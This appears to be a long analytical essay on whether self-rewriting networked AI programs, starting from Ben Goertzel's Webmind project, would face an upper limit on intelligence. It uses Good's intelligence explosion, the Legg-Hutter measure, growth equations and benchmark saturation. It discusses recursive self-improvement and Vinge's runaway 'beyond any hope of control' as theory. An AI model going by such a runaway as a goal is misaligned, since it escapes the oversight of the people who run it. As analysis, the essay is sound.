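# Whether networked AI systems that rewrite their own programs would face an upper limit on intelligence

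## Webmind and the argument that self-rewriting programs have no ceiling

Webmind was an artificial intelligence program that the mathematician Ben Goertzel and his colleagues designed between 1997 and 2001 at Webmind Inc., a New York start-up. They intended it to run across many computers connected by the Internet, to learn from what it read and from talking with people, and eventually to rewrite its own source code to become more intelligent. Goertzel expected its intelligence to then grow exponentially, because a program that rewrites itself well should also get better at rewriting itself. Intelligence could grow exponentially for some years and still reach a limit. The Webmind writings argue for exponential growth, but not for the stronger claim that such programs, working together across a network, would have no upper limit on their intelligence.

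### The company and its design

Webmind Inc. began in August 1997 as Intelligenesis Corporation. In *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript from the spring of 2001, Goertzel, Wang and colleagues describe a main office in New York, a large engineering office in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and small offices in New Zealand and Australia. The AI team had 50 scientists and engineers at its peak, and Webmind as a whole at one point employed 130 people. To pay for the research, the company sold simpler products, including a program that forecast financial markets from the news and another that sorted documents into categories, but revenue stayed small. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) writes that a foreign media company backed out of an investment after eight months of negotiation, and that much of the next funding round then fell through. The firm closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel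 stayed in the field, and *Goertzel CV May 2021* (2021) lists him as chief executive of SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, and chairman of the Artificial General Intelligence Society.

A Webmind stored knowledge as nodes and links. A node could stand for a word, a document or a procedure, and a link for a relation between nodes. Many processes worked on the same web at once. One drew logical inferences, another followed loose associations, and another created new concepts by simulating evolution. Goertzel held that intelligence would emerge from their interaction.

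Price was a major reason for running Webmind on a network. Goertzel and Goertzel, in *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript, recall early trials on two supercomputers. One was a Cray, whose processors all had to perform the same operation at once. The other, the Connection Machine, let each processor work independently, but it was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good workstations. By the mid-1990s ordinary PCs were catching up with both, so the first Webmind was to run on PCs and perhaps a few high-end servers.

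In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) lays out a plan for the Internet as a whole. Clusters of AI servers sit at the centre, and each cluster is a separate mind. Some are Webminds and others may be different AI systems, but they communicate in a common language. The team had designed one, called KNOW, for exchanges between Webminds. Commercial servers surround these clusters, handling things like orders and warehouse stock and drawing on the AI servers for intelligence. People's own computers are at the edge. PC owners could download a small program called Webworld, which would do some background thinking for the central minds, much as the SETI@home project used home computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life.

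Webworld was especially important for self-rewriting. A Webmind's most computationally demanding task was what the team called schema learning, the discovery of new procedures for perceiving, acting and thinking. A Webmind is one very large procedure, so improving its own code is also schema learning. The program would represent its Java code in its own internal format, reason about it, and mutate and recombine pieces of it. This work doesn't have to happen in real time, so thousands or even millions of borrowed PCs could do it slowly in the background.

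The team achieved only part of its plan. Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to combine all the parts, but Goertzel admits it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach. It also had hundreds of interacting parameters, and experiments ran too slowly for anyone to find good values for them. One engineer then rewrote the most critical parts of the system, which had more than 750,000 lines of Java, in about 5,000 lines of C, and the team expected its redesign to raise the speed by several orders of magnitude. Here people were making roughly the kind of improvement that a Webmind was eventually supposed to make to itself.

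### Four steps, and the dates Goertzel gave them

Goertzel's route from this program to superhuman intelligence has four steps. First, someone builds a fairly intelligent AI that people can teach and talk with. Second, they teach it programming languages, algorithms and data structures. Third, it begins to write, optimise and rewrite simple programs. Fourth, once it has enough experience of software engineering and knows enough mathematics and AI theory, it starts to improve itself, and a "hard takeoff" to superhuman intelligence begins. Goertzel thought the second step would be easier than it sounds, because a program that runs on the Internet has more direct contact with software than with weather or politics. He gives one reason for expecting acceleration at the fourth step: "Each time it improves itself, its capacity to improve itself will increase". He offers no measurements to support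 this and concedes that the exponent of the growth curve is unknown, though he guesses that the growth would take years rather than hours.

Goertzel deliberately placed self-modification after the AI had become fairly intelligent. He understood Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute to help bring about such a takeoff safely, to favour using self-modification from the very start to reach that first level of intelligence. Goertzel saw no good way to do that. A small self-modifying program is easy to write, but it is not intelligent. Intelligence on affordable computers takes many specialised structures, which make the program big and hard to understand, optimise and improve. The AI therefore has to be competent at engineering before it starts modifying its own code.

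Goertzel dated these steps several times, and the dates differ. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001), another version of the same April 2001 article, gives a longer minimum wait for the first working program.

| Text | First version that can converse | Version that rewrites its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and colleagues, *Digital Intuition*, March 2001 | 1 to 3 years (2002 to 2004) | 1 to 3 years more (2003 to 2007) |
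| Goertzel, *Webmind*, April 2001 | 9 to 24 months (early 2002 to spring 2003) | about 2 years more (2004 to 2005) |
| Goertzel, *The Webmind AI Engine*, April 2001 | 18 to 24 months (late 2002 to spring 2003) | about 2 years more (late 2004 to 2005) |

The latest of the four dates comes from Goertzel's then-forthcoming book *Creating Internet Intelligence*, which put Webminds that rewrite their own Java code "a decade or so" away. Leitl (2000) reproduced and mocked a long excerpt containing this forecast in *Re*, a post to a mailing list. In his shorter April forecasts, Goertzel predicted a program dramatically smarter than people before 2010. Those forecasts assumed new funding, and he published them while he was looking for it, which is a reason to discount them somewhat.

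No Webmind held the "moderately intelligent conversations" that Goertzel expected in 2002. Fluent conversation with a computer arrived about twenty years later, from large neural networks trained on text, a different design from Webmind's. Goertzel was badly wrong about how hard the first step would be. The fourth step had still not happened when Der Spiegel (2026) reported a statement on recursive self-improvement by Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. In recursive self-improvement, a system rewrites itself and each improvement also makes it better at finding the next one. Anthropic wrote that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". The missed dates are not evidence for or against a ceiling, because the Webmind project stopped before any program had begun to improve itself.

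### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea is older than Webmind. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes this passage at length. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

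Good's argument holds up to a point. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to find a better design than theirs if one exists. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds, and to the one after that. But each step depends on a better design existing, so the argument supports further gains in machine intelligence only until better designs run out, and it doesn't show that they never will.

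Goertzel's process can start with a less capable machine than Good's, which has to beat people at everything before the explosion begins. Goertzel expected the first Webmind to be a good deal stupider than people overall, but his loop needs only a program with real skill in software, mathematics and AI. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, had already suggested that large computer networks and their users might "wake up", which he listed among the routes to superhuman intelligence.

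Later retellings of Good's idea can make the process sound endless. Scientific American describes a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself, producing version after version, each smarter than the last. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero played itself millions of times and within days overtook earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. This is a striking case of improvement without human examples, but a weak case of self-rewriting, because the program used a learning method that its engineers had written and did not change that method.

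### The argument set out as premises

The no-ceiling claim does not depend on the details of Goertzel's design. Let "webmind", in lower case, mean any AI program that runs as a mind across networked computers. The argument then runs:

1. A webmind that is good enough at programming can improve its own program.
2. Each improvement raises its ability to make the next one.
3. The improvements follow one another without a break.
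4. Webminds on a network share what each of them gains.
5. Therefore there is no upper limit to the intelligence that webminds can reach.

Goertzel asserts the first premise when he writes that once an AI can optimise simple programs, "there is nothing stopping it from turning its ability upon itself". The best reason to hesitate over this premise is his own objection to Yudkowsky. A mind of several hundred thousand lines is very different from a simple program, and Goertzel himself says such a mind is hard for anyone to improve.

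That same difficulty affects the second premise, which is Goertzel's key sentence. It may mean only that a better program is a better programmer, which is plausible, or it may mean that the programmer improves at least as fast as the work gets harder, so that the gains do not shrink. Exponential growth requires the second meaning. If each round leaves a more intricate program with fewer obvious faults, a webmind could become steadily more skilled and still gain less from each round.

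As for the third premise, Goertzel and colleagues predicted that version 2.0 would be "continually improving its own intelligence" alongside the human engineers. Until then, Webmind's progress had repeatedly stalled. Goertzel's first prototype, in 1994, did little except exhaust the computer's memory. The team rewrote the core of the system from scratch in 1999 and 2000, and a year later version 0.5 proved too slow to teach. Each time, people got past the problem, usually by redesigning the system or moving to more powerful machines. A webmind left to itself would have to solve such problems alone, even when it needed something it could not write, such as hardware.

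The fullest statement of the fourth premise is in the book excerpt that Leitl reproduced. Goertzel proposed to program each Webmind so that its happiness rises when those around it are happy. Webminds would then want to give one another their best answers, and resources when needed, which would make the whole community more intelligent. They could also combine their code in offspring with two parents or with 100,000, so that one program's improvements could reach the others. Goertzel acknowledged that the company had run simulations that supported the idea but had not yet built a large network of Webminds. He also recognized that a single selfish Webmind among generous ones would have an advantage and that others would copy it. He proposed that Webminds refuse to deal with selfish programs, but this would reward programs that were good at disguising their selfishness. Connecting machines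 therefore does not ensure that they will share, and a network needs some way to secure sharing.

In the passages where he describes self-modification, Goertzel does not conclude that intelligence has no ceiling. He comes closest with the phrase "exponentially accelerating artificial superintelligence" and with the hope of a system that makes itself smarter and smarter, but both concern the direction and pace of improvement. Elsewhere he and his colleagues treat minds as finite. Pei Wang, the company's director of research, included finite computing power and storage in his definition of an intelligent system, and Goertzel agreed that any real physical system that achieves complex goals has to be finite. The book excerpt attributes some of the troubles of any society, including one made up of Webminds, to "the finitude of mind". The forecast of a program dramatically smarter than people also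 assumes much more powerful hardware as well as better code.

Vinge goes further than Goertzel. He sees no reason why minds greater than ours should not create still more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale, and he calls the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". This is a strong form of the second and third premises, but it concerns speed and human powerlessness, and a process could escape all human control and still reach a limit. Good predicted that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, but they could do that and then stop improving. The claim that intelligence has no limit is therefore best read as an extension of the Webmind argument, not as Goertzel's own thesis.

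### Three things that "limit" can mean

Part of the appeal of the no-ceiling claim comes from the word "limit", which covers three different situations.

A *level ceiling* is a finite amount of intelligence that a system cannot exceed, however long it runs. A system can have such a ceiling and still improve forever. Suppose a scale of intelligence ends at 100, and a webmind at 50 closes half the remaining distance with every rewrite. It goes to 75, then 87.5, then 93.75. The rewrites can continue without end, each version smarter than the one before, but no version reaches 100.

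A *rate ceiling* is a maximum speed of improvement. A webmind that gains ten points a year, its maximum, will eventually pass any score on a scale that has no end. Goertzel's guess that the takeoff would last years and not minutes concerns this speed and has no bearing on how intelligent the program would finally become. The rate may matter more than the final level to people living through the takeoff, because it determines how much time they have to react.

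A *plateau* is a period when improvement stops or nearly stops in practice. Vinge described how a plateau might make his own prediction fail. Computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further progress, and nothing would ever "wake up". Webmind was on a small plateau early in 2001, with a program too slow to teach, and its engineers believed that better code would end it. A plateau may or may not lie at a level ceiling. The two cases can look alike from the inside, because a system stops improving both when no improvements remain and when it fails to find the next one.

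The third premise, if true, rules out a plateau. The second, in its strong meaning, rules out a slowdown for as long as it holds, though some outside constraint could still cap the speed. Sharing between webminds can spread a gain faster and bring more minds to the search for the next one. None of the four premises covers whether a webmind always has a higher level to reach, so they don't rule out a level ceiling.

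## What it would mean for intelligence to have a maximum

Whether a webmind can always become more intelligent depends on how we measure intelligence. Goertzel defines it as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". This definition sets no maximum, because someone can usually describe a more complex goal than the one a program has achieved. It also provides no unit for determining whether a program has doubled its intelligence, so the forecast of exponential growth has no exact meaning until someone adds a scale.

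Goertzel later added two more scales in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). The first scores a system by its expected performance on goals drawn from one probability distribution, in environments drawn from another. If the score on every goal has a maximum, so does the expected score. The second scale adjusts the score for the computing that the system uses. A webmind with the maximum score on the first scale could therefore still be far from the maximum on the second, and could improve by getting the same results with half the computing.

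### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from a definition close to Goertzel's, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They deliberately leave out efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than the person.

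In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The rewards define the goal, so a chess environment might pay out for a win. The agent's intelligence is then a single sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence, and μ is one environment. Σ means a sum over all of the infinitely many environments that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count more. This weighting is Legg and Hutter's version of Occam's razor, the principle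 of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that can expect rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5, and no agent could score more than 0.875.

The total cannot exceed 1, even with infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V is never above 1. The weights also add up to at most 1, because the programs use a code in which no complete program is the beginning of another. If you toss a coin for each bit, the chance of spelling out a particular program of K bits is 2^(−K). Two different programs cannot both come up, since one would have to begin with the other, so their chances add up to at most 1.

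A broad but simple learner scores higher on this measure than a brilliant specialist. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because it fails in almost every environment except chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, reaches the highest possible score. At each turn, AIXI considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It works through all the ways the interaction could continue and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can do this, because no program can compute K for every environment. A webmind is a program, so it can approach AIXI's score but not reach it. Even AIXI scores below 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

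Exponential growth cannot last on a scale with a maximum. A webmind that began at 0.01 and doubled its score every year would reach 0.64 after six years. A seventh doubling would take it to 1.28, which is above the maximum.

This proves less than it seems to, because Legg and Hutter capped rewards for technical reasons. Without a cap or a similar rule, two agents that collect rewards forever could both have infinite totals, making them impossible to compare. The usual solution is to give later rewards less weight. But if each turn's reward counts for 95% as much as the one before, the agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and Legg and Hutter did not want to limit foresight. They instead limited the total reward from each environment to 1. That choice is sensible, but it gives the scale a maximum regardless of which agents are measured.

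Most criticism concerns the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that measuring program length on a different reference computer can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), had to settle for an estimate when they turned the definition into a practical test. These problems make it hard to say which of two webminds is more intelligent, but they do not remove the ceiling, because if no score exceeds 1, any weights that add up to 1 give a total of at most 1.

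*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses another formal measure and identifies a different obstacle. It considers a machine that designs a second machine, and assumes that the designer knows the second machine's code and knows that its mathematical statements are true. The designer can then work out whatever the second machine could, so on this measure it cannot build anything more intelligent than itself. The paper leaves open the possibility that several designers could do so by collaborating, which could apply to a network of webminds. The assumption about truth is strong, though, because engineers regularly build programs without knowing that everything the programs will assert is true.

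### Stretching the scale

A bounded scale can be converted into an unbounded one without any change in the agents. If three programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on a test where 1 is perfect, counting the nines gives them scores of 1, 2 and 3. This new scale has no maximum, and a program could in principle climb it forever at a steady or even exponential rate while its score on the original scale approached 1.

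Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, makes the same point with chess. If perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and the best program at each time t before 1 has intelligence t, then intelligence rises steadily to perfection at time 1 without an explosion. But replacing intelligence I by 1/(1 − I), which keeps all programs in the same order, makes the number go to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible here, because a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly better than one at t. But he adds that among agents that are all close to perfect, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survive, as a split second decides a race, though he admits the analogy is weak.

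Long tasks give a better reason to measure reliability by its number of nines. Suppose that a job of 1,000 steps fails if any step goes wrong, and that errors at different steps are independent.

| Chance of getting one step right | 1/(1 − chance) | Nines | Chance of finishing all 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3 | 37% |
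| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 4 | 90% |

The last three rows are almost the same on the first scale, but the differences between them determine whether rewriting hundreds of thousands of lines of its own code is hopeless or routine for a webmind. Once the chance of finishing that job reaches 99.9%, greater reliability matters only for longer jobs.

Stretching a scale does not change the order of the agents on it. If one agent does at least as well as every other, it ranks first on every stretched version of the scale, whether its score is 1 or infinity. Finding a scale with no top number therefore does little to support the claim that intelligence has no ceiling. For that claim to hold, a better webmind must be possible after every webmind, and the improvements must keep making a difference to what webminds can do.

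### Thinking faster and thinking better

Much of the improvement that Goertzel's team hoped for in 2001 was in speed. On the Legg-Hutter measure, a program that runs a thousand times faster but takes exactly the same actions gets the same score, because the environment does not advance until the program acts. Hutter also questions more generally whether one program is more intelligent than another if both respond identically to everything and differ only in speed.

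Hutter considers what happens when an agent, its environment, or both speed up. If the agent and its whole environment speed up together, nothing changes for the agent, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but new information reaches it more slowly by its own clock. There may be a limit to how much anyone can do by thinking harder about the same few facts. If only the environment speeds up, the agent has more information for each decision but less time to think about it. Hutter's plainest example is that people are more intelligent than dogs, and not because they are faster.

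In practice speed and quality are hard to separate. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, so faster hardware gives them better answers in the same time. Hutter points out that this works best for well-defined problems of search and planning, where some methods would reach the perfect answer with unlimited computing. On messier problems that involve learning, many methods level off below the best possible result however much computing they get. A webmind whose methods had leveled off would need a better method to improve further, because faster machines would not be enough.

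### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Hutter's case for a bound on intelligence begins with noughts and crosses. The game has perfect strategies, which people and programs can learn easily and nobody can improve on. In a world consisting only of this game, intelligence would have a maximum that everyone could soon reach. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer we could build in practice could do this. Chess players can therefore keep improving for a very long time without ever reaching perfect play.

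Hutter does not think these games settle the question for the real world, which is vastly richer than chess and perhaps unlimited. He concludes that the existence of a most intelligent agent appears to imply an upper bound on intelligence, "but this is not necessarily so". If humans were already close to AIXI, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. Hutter doubts that we are so close but says he cannot rule it out.

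In some tasks, chaos keeps performance well short of perfect. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, it grows 1,024-fold in 20 days. To forecast 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, a webmind would need starting data about 1,000 times more precise, and for 40 days further, about a million times more precise. Even if its instruments improved exponentially, the range of its forecasts would grow only at a steady pace. Better reasoning can remove errors in the forecasting model, but the webmind would still need more precise measurements.

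The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence concludes from this kind of uncertainty that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, since good decisions depend on good predictions. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but replies that those limits need not be anywhere near human ability. His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of forecasters led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that competed in a contest to predict world events. The project's best forecasters, called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than its other forecasters were 100 days ahead. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their predictions, and Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the rest. The other forecasters could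 evidently have made much better predictions from the information available.

Sotala expects machines to go further in the same direction. People's mental simulations tend to handle about three causes and six steps, whereas existing computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. A field can also become more predictable as theory improves, as weather forecasting did when meteorology replaced guesswork. An agent can also do well without seeing far ahead. Expert players of most games cannot plan a win from the first move, but they respond to each new position better than novices do. Sotala adds that the size of the birth canal and the energy that brains consume have held back human intelligence, so it would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the human level.

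That is a good argument against a limit just above human intelligence. Sotala himself expects sharply diminishing returns at some point and says nobody knows where. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, similarly holds that the human brain is "nowhere near" the most intelligent arrangement of matter and energy that the known laws of physics allow. He is stressing how far intelligence could exceed ours, but the comparison makes sense only if some arrangement is the most intelligent, or at least if physics sets a bound.

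Other tasks have no last step. A mathematician can always look for another theorem, and an engineer for a better machine. But an endless task does not by itself require endless intelligence. There are infinitely many prime numbers, and a program of a few lines, given enough time and memory, could keep finding larger ones for ever without becoming more intelligent. The no-ceiling claim requires an endless supply of tasks that each need a better method than the last and that some webmind can actually solve. Difficulty alone is not enough, because there are problems that no program can solve.

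### Full marks in mathematics

People measure real AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and every benchmark has a maximum score. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly systems can now approach it. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site QbitAI, recounts the benchmark's history. Epoch AI released the first three tiers in November 2024, when leading models solved under 2% of the problems. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers who each condensed some weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. The best model then scored about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem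 that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer be used to tell the strongest models apart.

To anyone who had only the Tier 4 scores, progress would now appear to stop. A model ten times as capable as GPT-6 Astra, by whatever measure, could gain at most 2.4 percentage points. Errors in a test can also create a false ceiling below full marks. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others, so a flawless mathematician might have lost marks on the original version.

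A harder test shows how much room for improvement remained. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026, chosen from a collection of questions associated with Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Five models were tested, each with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the others solved none. It therefore scored near the bottom of this test despite scoring near the top of the earlier one. If models one day solve all 68 problems, we would again learn little about how much further they can improve.

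Combining tests can postpone saturation. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores can exceed 100 because they are not percentages. But such an index can keep separating the best models only as long as people supply problems that some of those models fail to solve.

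### Intelligence without a score

Some critics think finding problems is a more important part of intelligence than solving them. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that definitions like Goertzel's and Legg and Hutter's take the agent, its environment and its goals as given and measure only how well the agent performs. In their view, general intelligence starts earlier, when a system forms a perspective from which something counts as a problem. They argue that a universal goal that includes all others would not fix the definitions, because whatever an agent did to serve one part of that goal would damage another. They propose treating intelligence as a process in which agents, boundaries and goals take shape through interaction, and they call this open-ended intelligence.

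They also argue that the standard definition excludes environments that contain other intelligent agents. This goes too far, because Legg and Hutter's sum covers every environment that a program can describe, including a world full of other learning programs. The objection about goals is stronger, since the rewards in the Legg-Hutter set-up come from outside the agent's control. If a webmind rewrote its own goals, this measure would not record the change.

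The idea suits a network of minds well. In an earlier essay, *Cognitive Development of the Web*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) hoped that the Web, as a system of people and computers, would support "continuous open-ended intelligence expansion", by which they meant a growing ability to make sense of oneself, others and the world. Such a process need never finish, and it has no maximum score because it is not scored. For the same reason, it cannot support Goertzel's forecast of exponential growth, since one cannot say that it has gone twice as far as it had a year ago.

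## What exponential and continuous growth implies about a ceiling

The Webmind argument is that intelligence will grow exponentially because each improvement helps with the next. The no-ceiling claim is that intelligence therefore has no limit. Neither conclusion follows from its premise, even if people agree on a scale of intelligence with no highest score.

### How much each gain helps the next

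Much of the work on self-improving AI uses one equation for growth, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to economics:

dI/dt = c × I^p

I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p is how strongly that speed depends on the system's current intelligence. Doubling the intelligence doubles the speed of improvement if p is 1, raises it by only 41% if p is 0.5, and halves it if p is −1.

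Starting from I = 1, the equation has the solution I = e^(ct) when p = 1 and I^(1 − p) = 1 + (1 − p)ct for any other p. The table sets c to 1, so its unit of time could be a week or a decade.

| p | Type of growth | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | infinite at time 2 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 1 | exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | like the square of time | 18 | 198 |
| 0 | steady | 99 | 9,999 |
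| −1 | like the square root of time | about 5,000 | about 50 million |

When p is above 1, intelligence reaches infinity at time 1/((p − 1)c). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that any growth at least this fast must reach infinity by then. It also proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time if p is 1 or less and c stays bounded.

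Goertzel's claim that each improvement increases the capacity to improve holds whenever p is above 0. At p = 0.5, a webmind with an intelligence of 100 improves ten times as fast as it did at 1, but its growth relative to its intelligence has slowed from 100% per unit of time to 10%. Exponential growth, in which that percentage stays constant, requires p to be exactly 1.

Diminishing returns alone do not create a limit. In the last row of the table, where p = −1, every improvement makes the next one slower, yet the webmind still eventually passes any level of intelligence. Ord's table of growth rates includes an exponent of −999, where intelligence grows like the thousandth root of time. Doubling it then takes about 2^1000 times as long as the system has already been running, but there is still no ceiling.

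The equation cannot produce a ceiling for any value of p, because the speed it gives is above zero at every level of intelligence. Ord points out that this is a by-product of the simple formula. Anyone who models self-improvement this way has already assumed that there is no ceiling.

### The same start with a ceiling

A small change to the exponential case adds one:

dI/dt = c × I × (1 − I/K)

This is the logistic equation, and K is a level ceiling. While I is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As I approaches K, the bracket approaches 0 and growth slows toward zero. If I starts at 1, the webmind begins growing at 98% of the exponential rate when K = 50, and at 99.98% when K = 5,000.

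| Time | Exponential | Logistic, K = 5,000 | Logistic, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 6.55 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 26.4 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 1,868 | 49.2 |

At time 1 the lowest curve is about 3% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary error in an intelligence test could hide. The curve with the higher ceiling is still within about 1% of the exponential at time 4, after a 54-fold increase. An observer could therefore watch a webmind grow exponentially for a long time without learning whether it had a ceiling.

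If growth were exactly logistic, three perfect measurements would in principle reveal the ceiling, K. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows why this rarely helps. Early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling, and small errors are enough to obscure it. In one of the paper's examples, growth is exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling and slows only after that. Curves with very different ceilings are then identical until the lowest one reaches its halfway point, so even perfect measurements taken before then could not tell them apart.

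People who think they can see a ceiling coming face the same difficulty. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. A July 2020 paper fitted the spread of COVID-19 and predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, but the count was at least ten times as high by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. They found that such forecasts typically place the turning point close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a similar bias, in which a fitted S-shaped curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

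AI researchers now disagree about whether AI progress follows an exponential or an S-shaped curve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates each model by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4, a model from 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes. METR fits an exponential to the rising horizons, whereas *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves and forecasts a plateau in the near future. However, that forecast partly follows from the paper's assumption that progress will level off unless there is a major breakthrough.

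The paper's own account of past progress also gives a reason not to treat a plateau as a ceiling, since one method can have a ceiling that the next does not share. The paper uses one curve for base models and another for reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The base-model curve began to slow just after the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, and reasoning drove much of the later progress.

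### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of self-improvement as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* describes recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter. A webmind that works on its own code adds to the optimisation power as it becomes more intelligent. Whether its growth speeds up depends on how recalcitrance changes.

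Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers two cases in which optimisation power rises linearly with intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly, perhaps because the system has already made the easy discoveries, the speed of improvement settles towards a constant. Benthall uses the second case to argue that an intelligence explosion may not happen. This is a good argument against acceleration, but the second case limits only the speed of improvement, so intelligence still grows without an upper limit.

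A level ceiling requires the stronger condition that recalcitrance becomes infinite at a finite level of intelligence. In the logistic equation, if optimisation power is cI, recalcitrance is 1/(1 − I/K), which becomes infinite as intelligence, I, reaches K. With K = 50, recalcitrance is 1.02 at the start, 2 when intelligence is 25, 50 when it is 49, and 500 when it is 49.9. Each equal step towards 50 takes more effort than the last, and no finite amount of effort is enough to reach it.

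Benthall finds infinite recalcitrance in parts of one important task, prediction. A program can get better at calculating how new evidence should change its beliefs, but it cannot exceed perfect accuracy or run faster than its hardware permits. Better data can also improve its predictions, and he identifies no bound for data. His analysis therefore gives a good reason to expect a ceiling on prediction for a webmind that can rewrite its code but has fixed hardware and data. It does not settle what would happen if the webmind could keep acquiring more of both.

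### Improvement without end and without a break

Programs usually improve one version at a time, so whether they face a ceiling also depends on how the gains add up. Suppose the first new version of a webmind gains 1 point, the next gains 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. The total gain never passes 2, just as the webmind that closed half the remaining distance with every rewrite never reached 100.

If the gains are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any number. It takes 83 versions to pass 5 points and 12,367 to pass 10. Ord uses this series to show that growth can be unlimited even when each round adds less than the one before. Both webminds improve forever with diminishing returns, but only the first has a ceiling, because its gains shrink faster.

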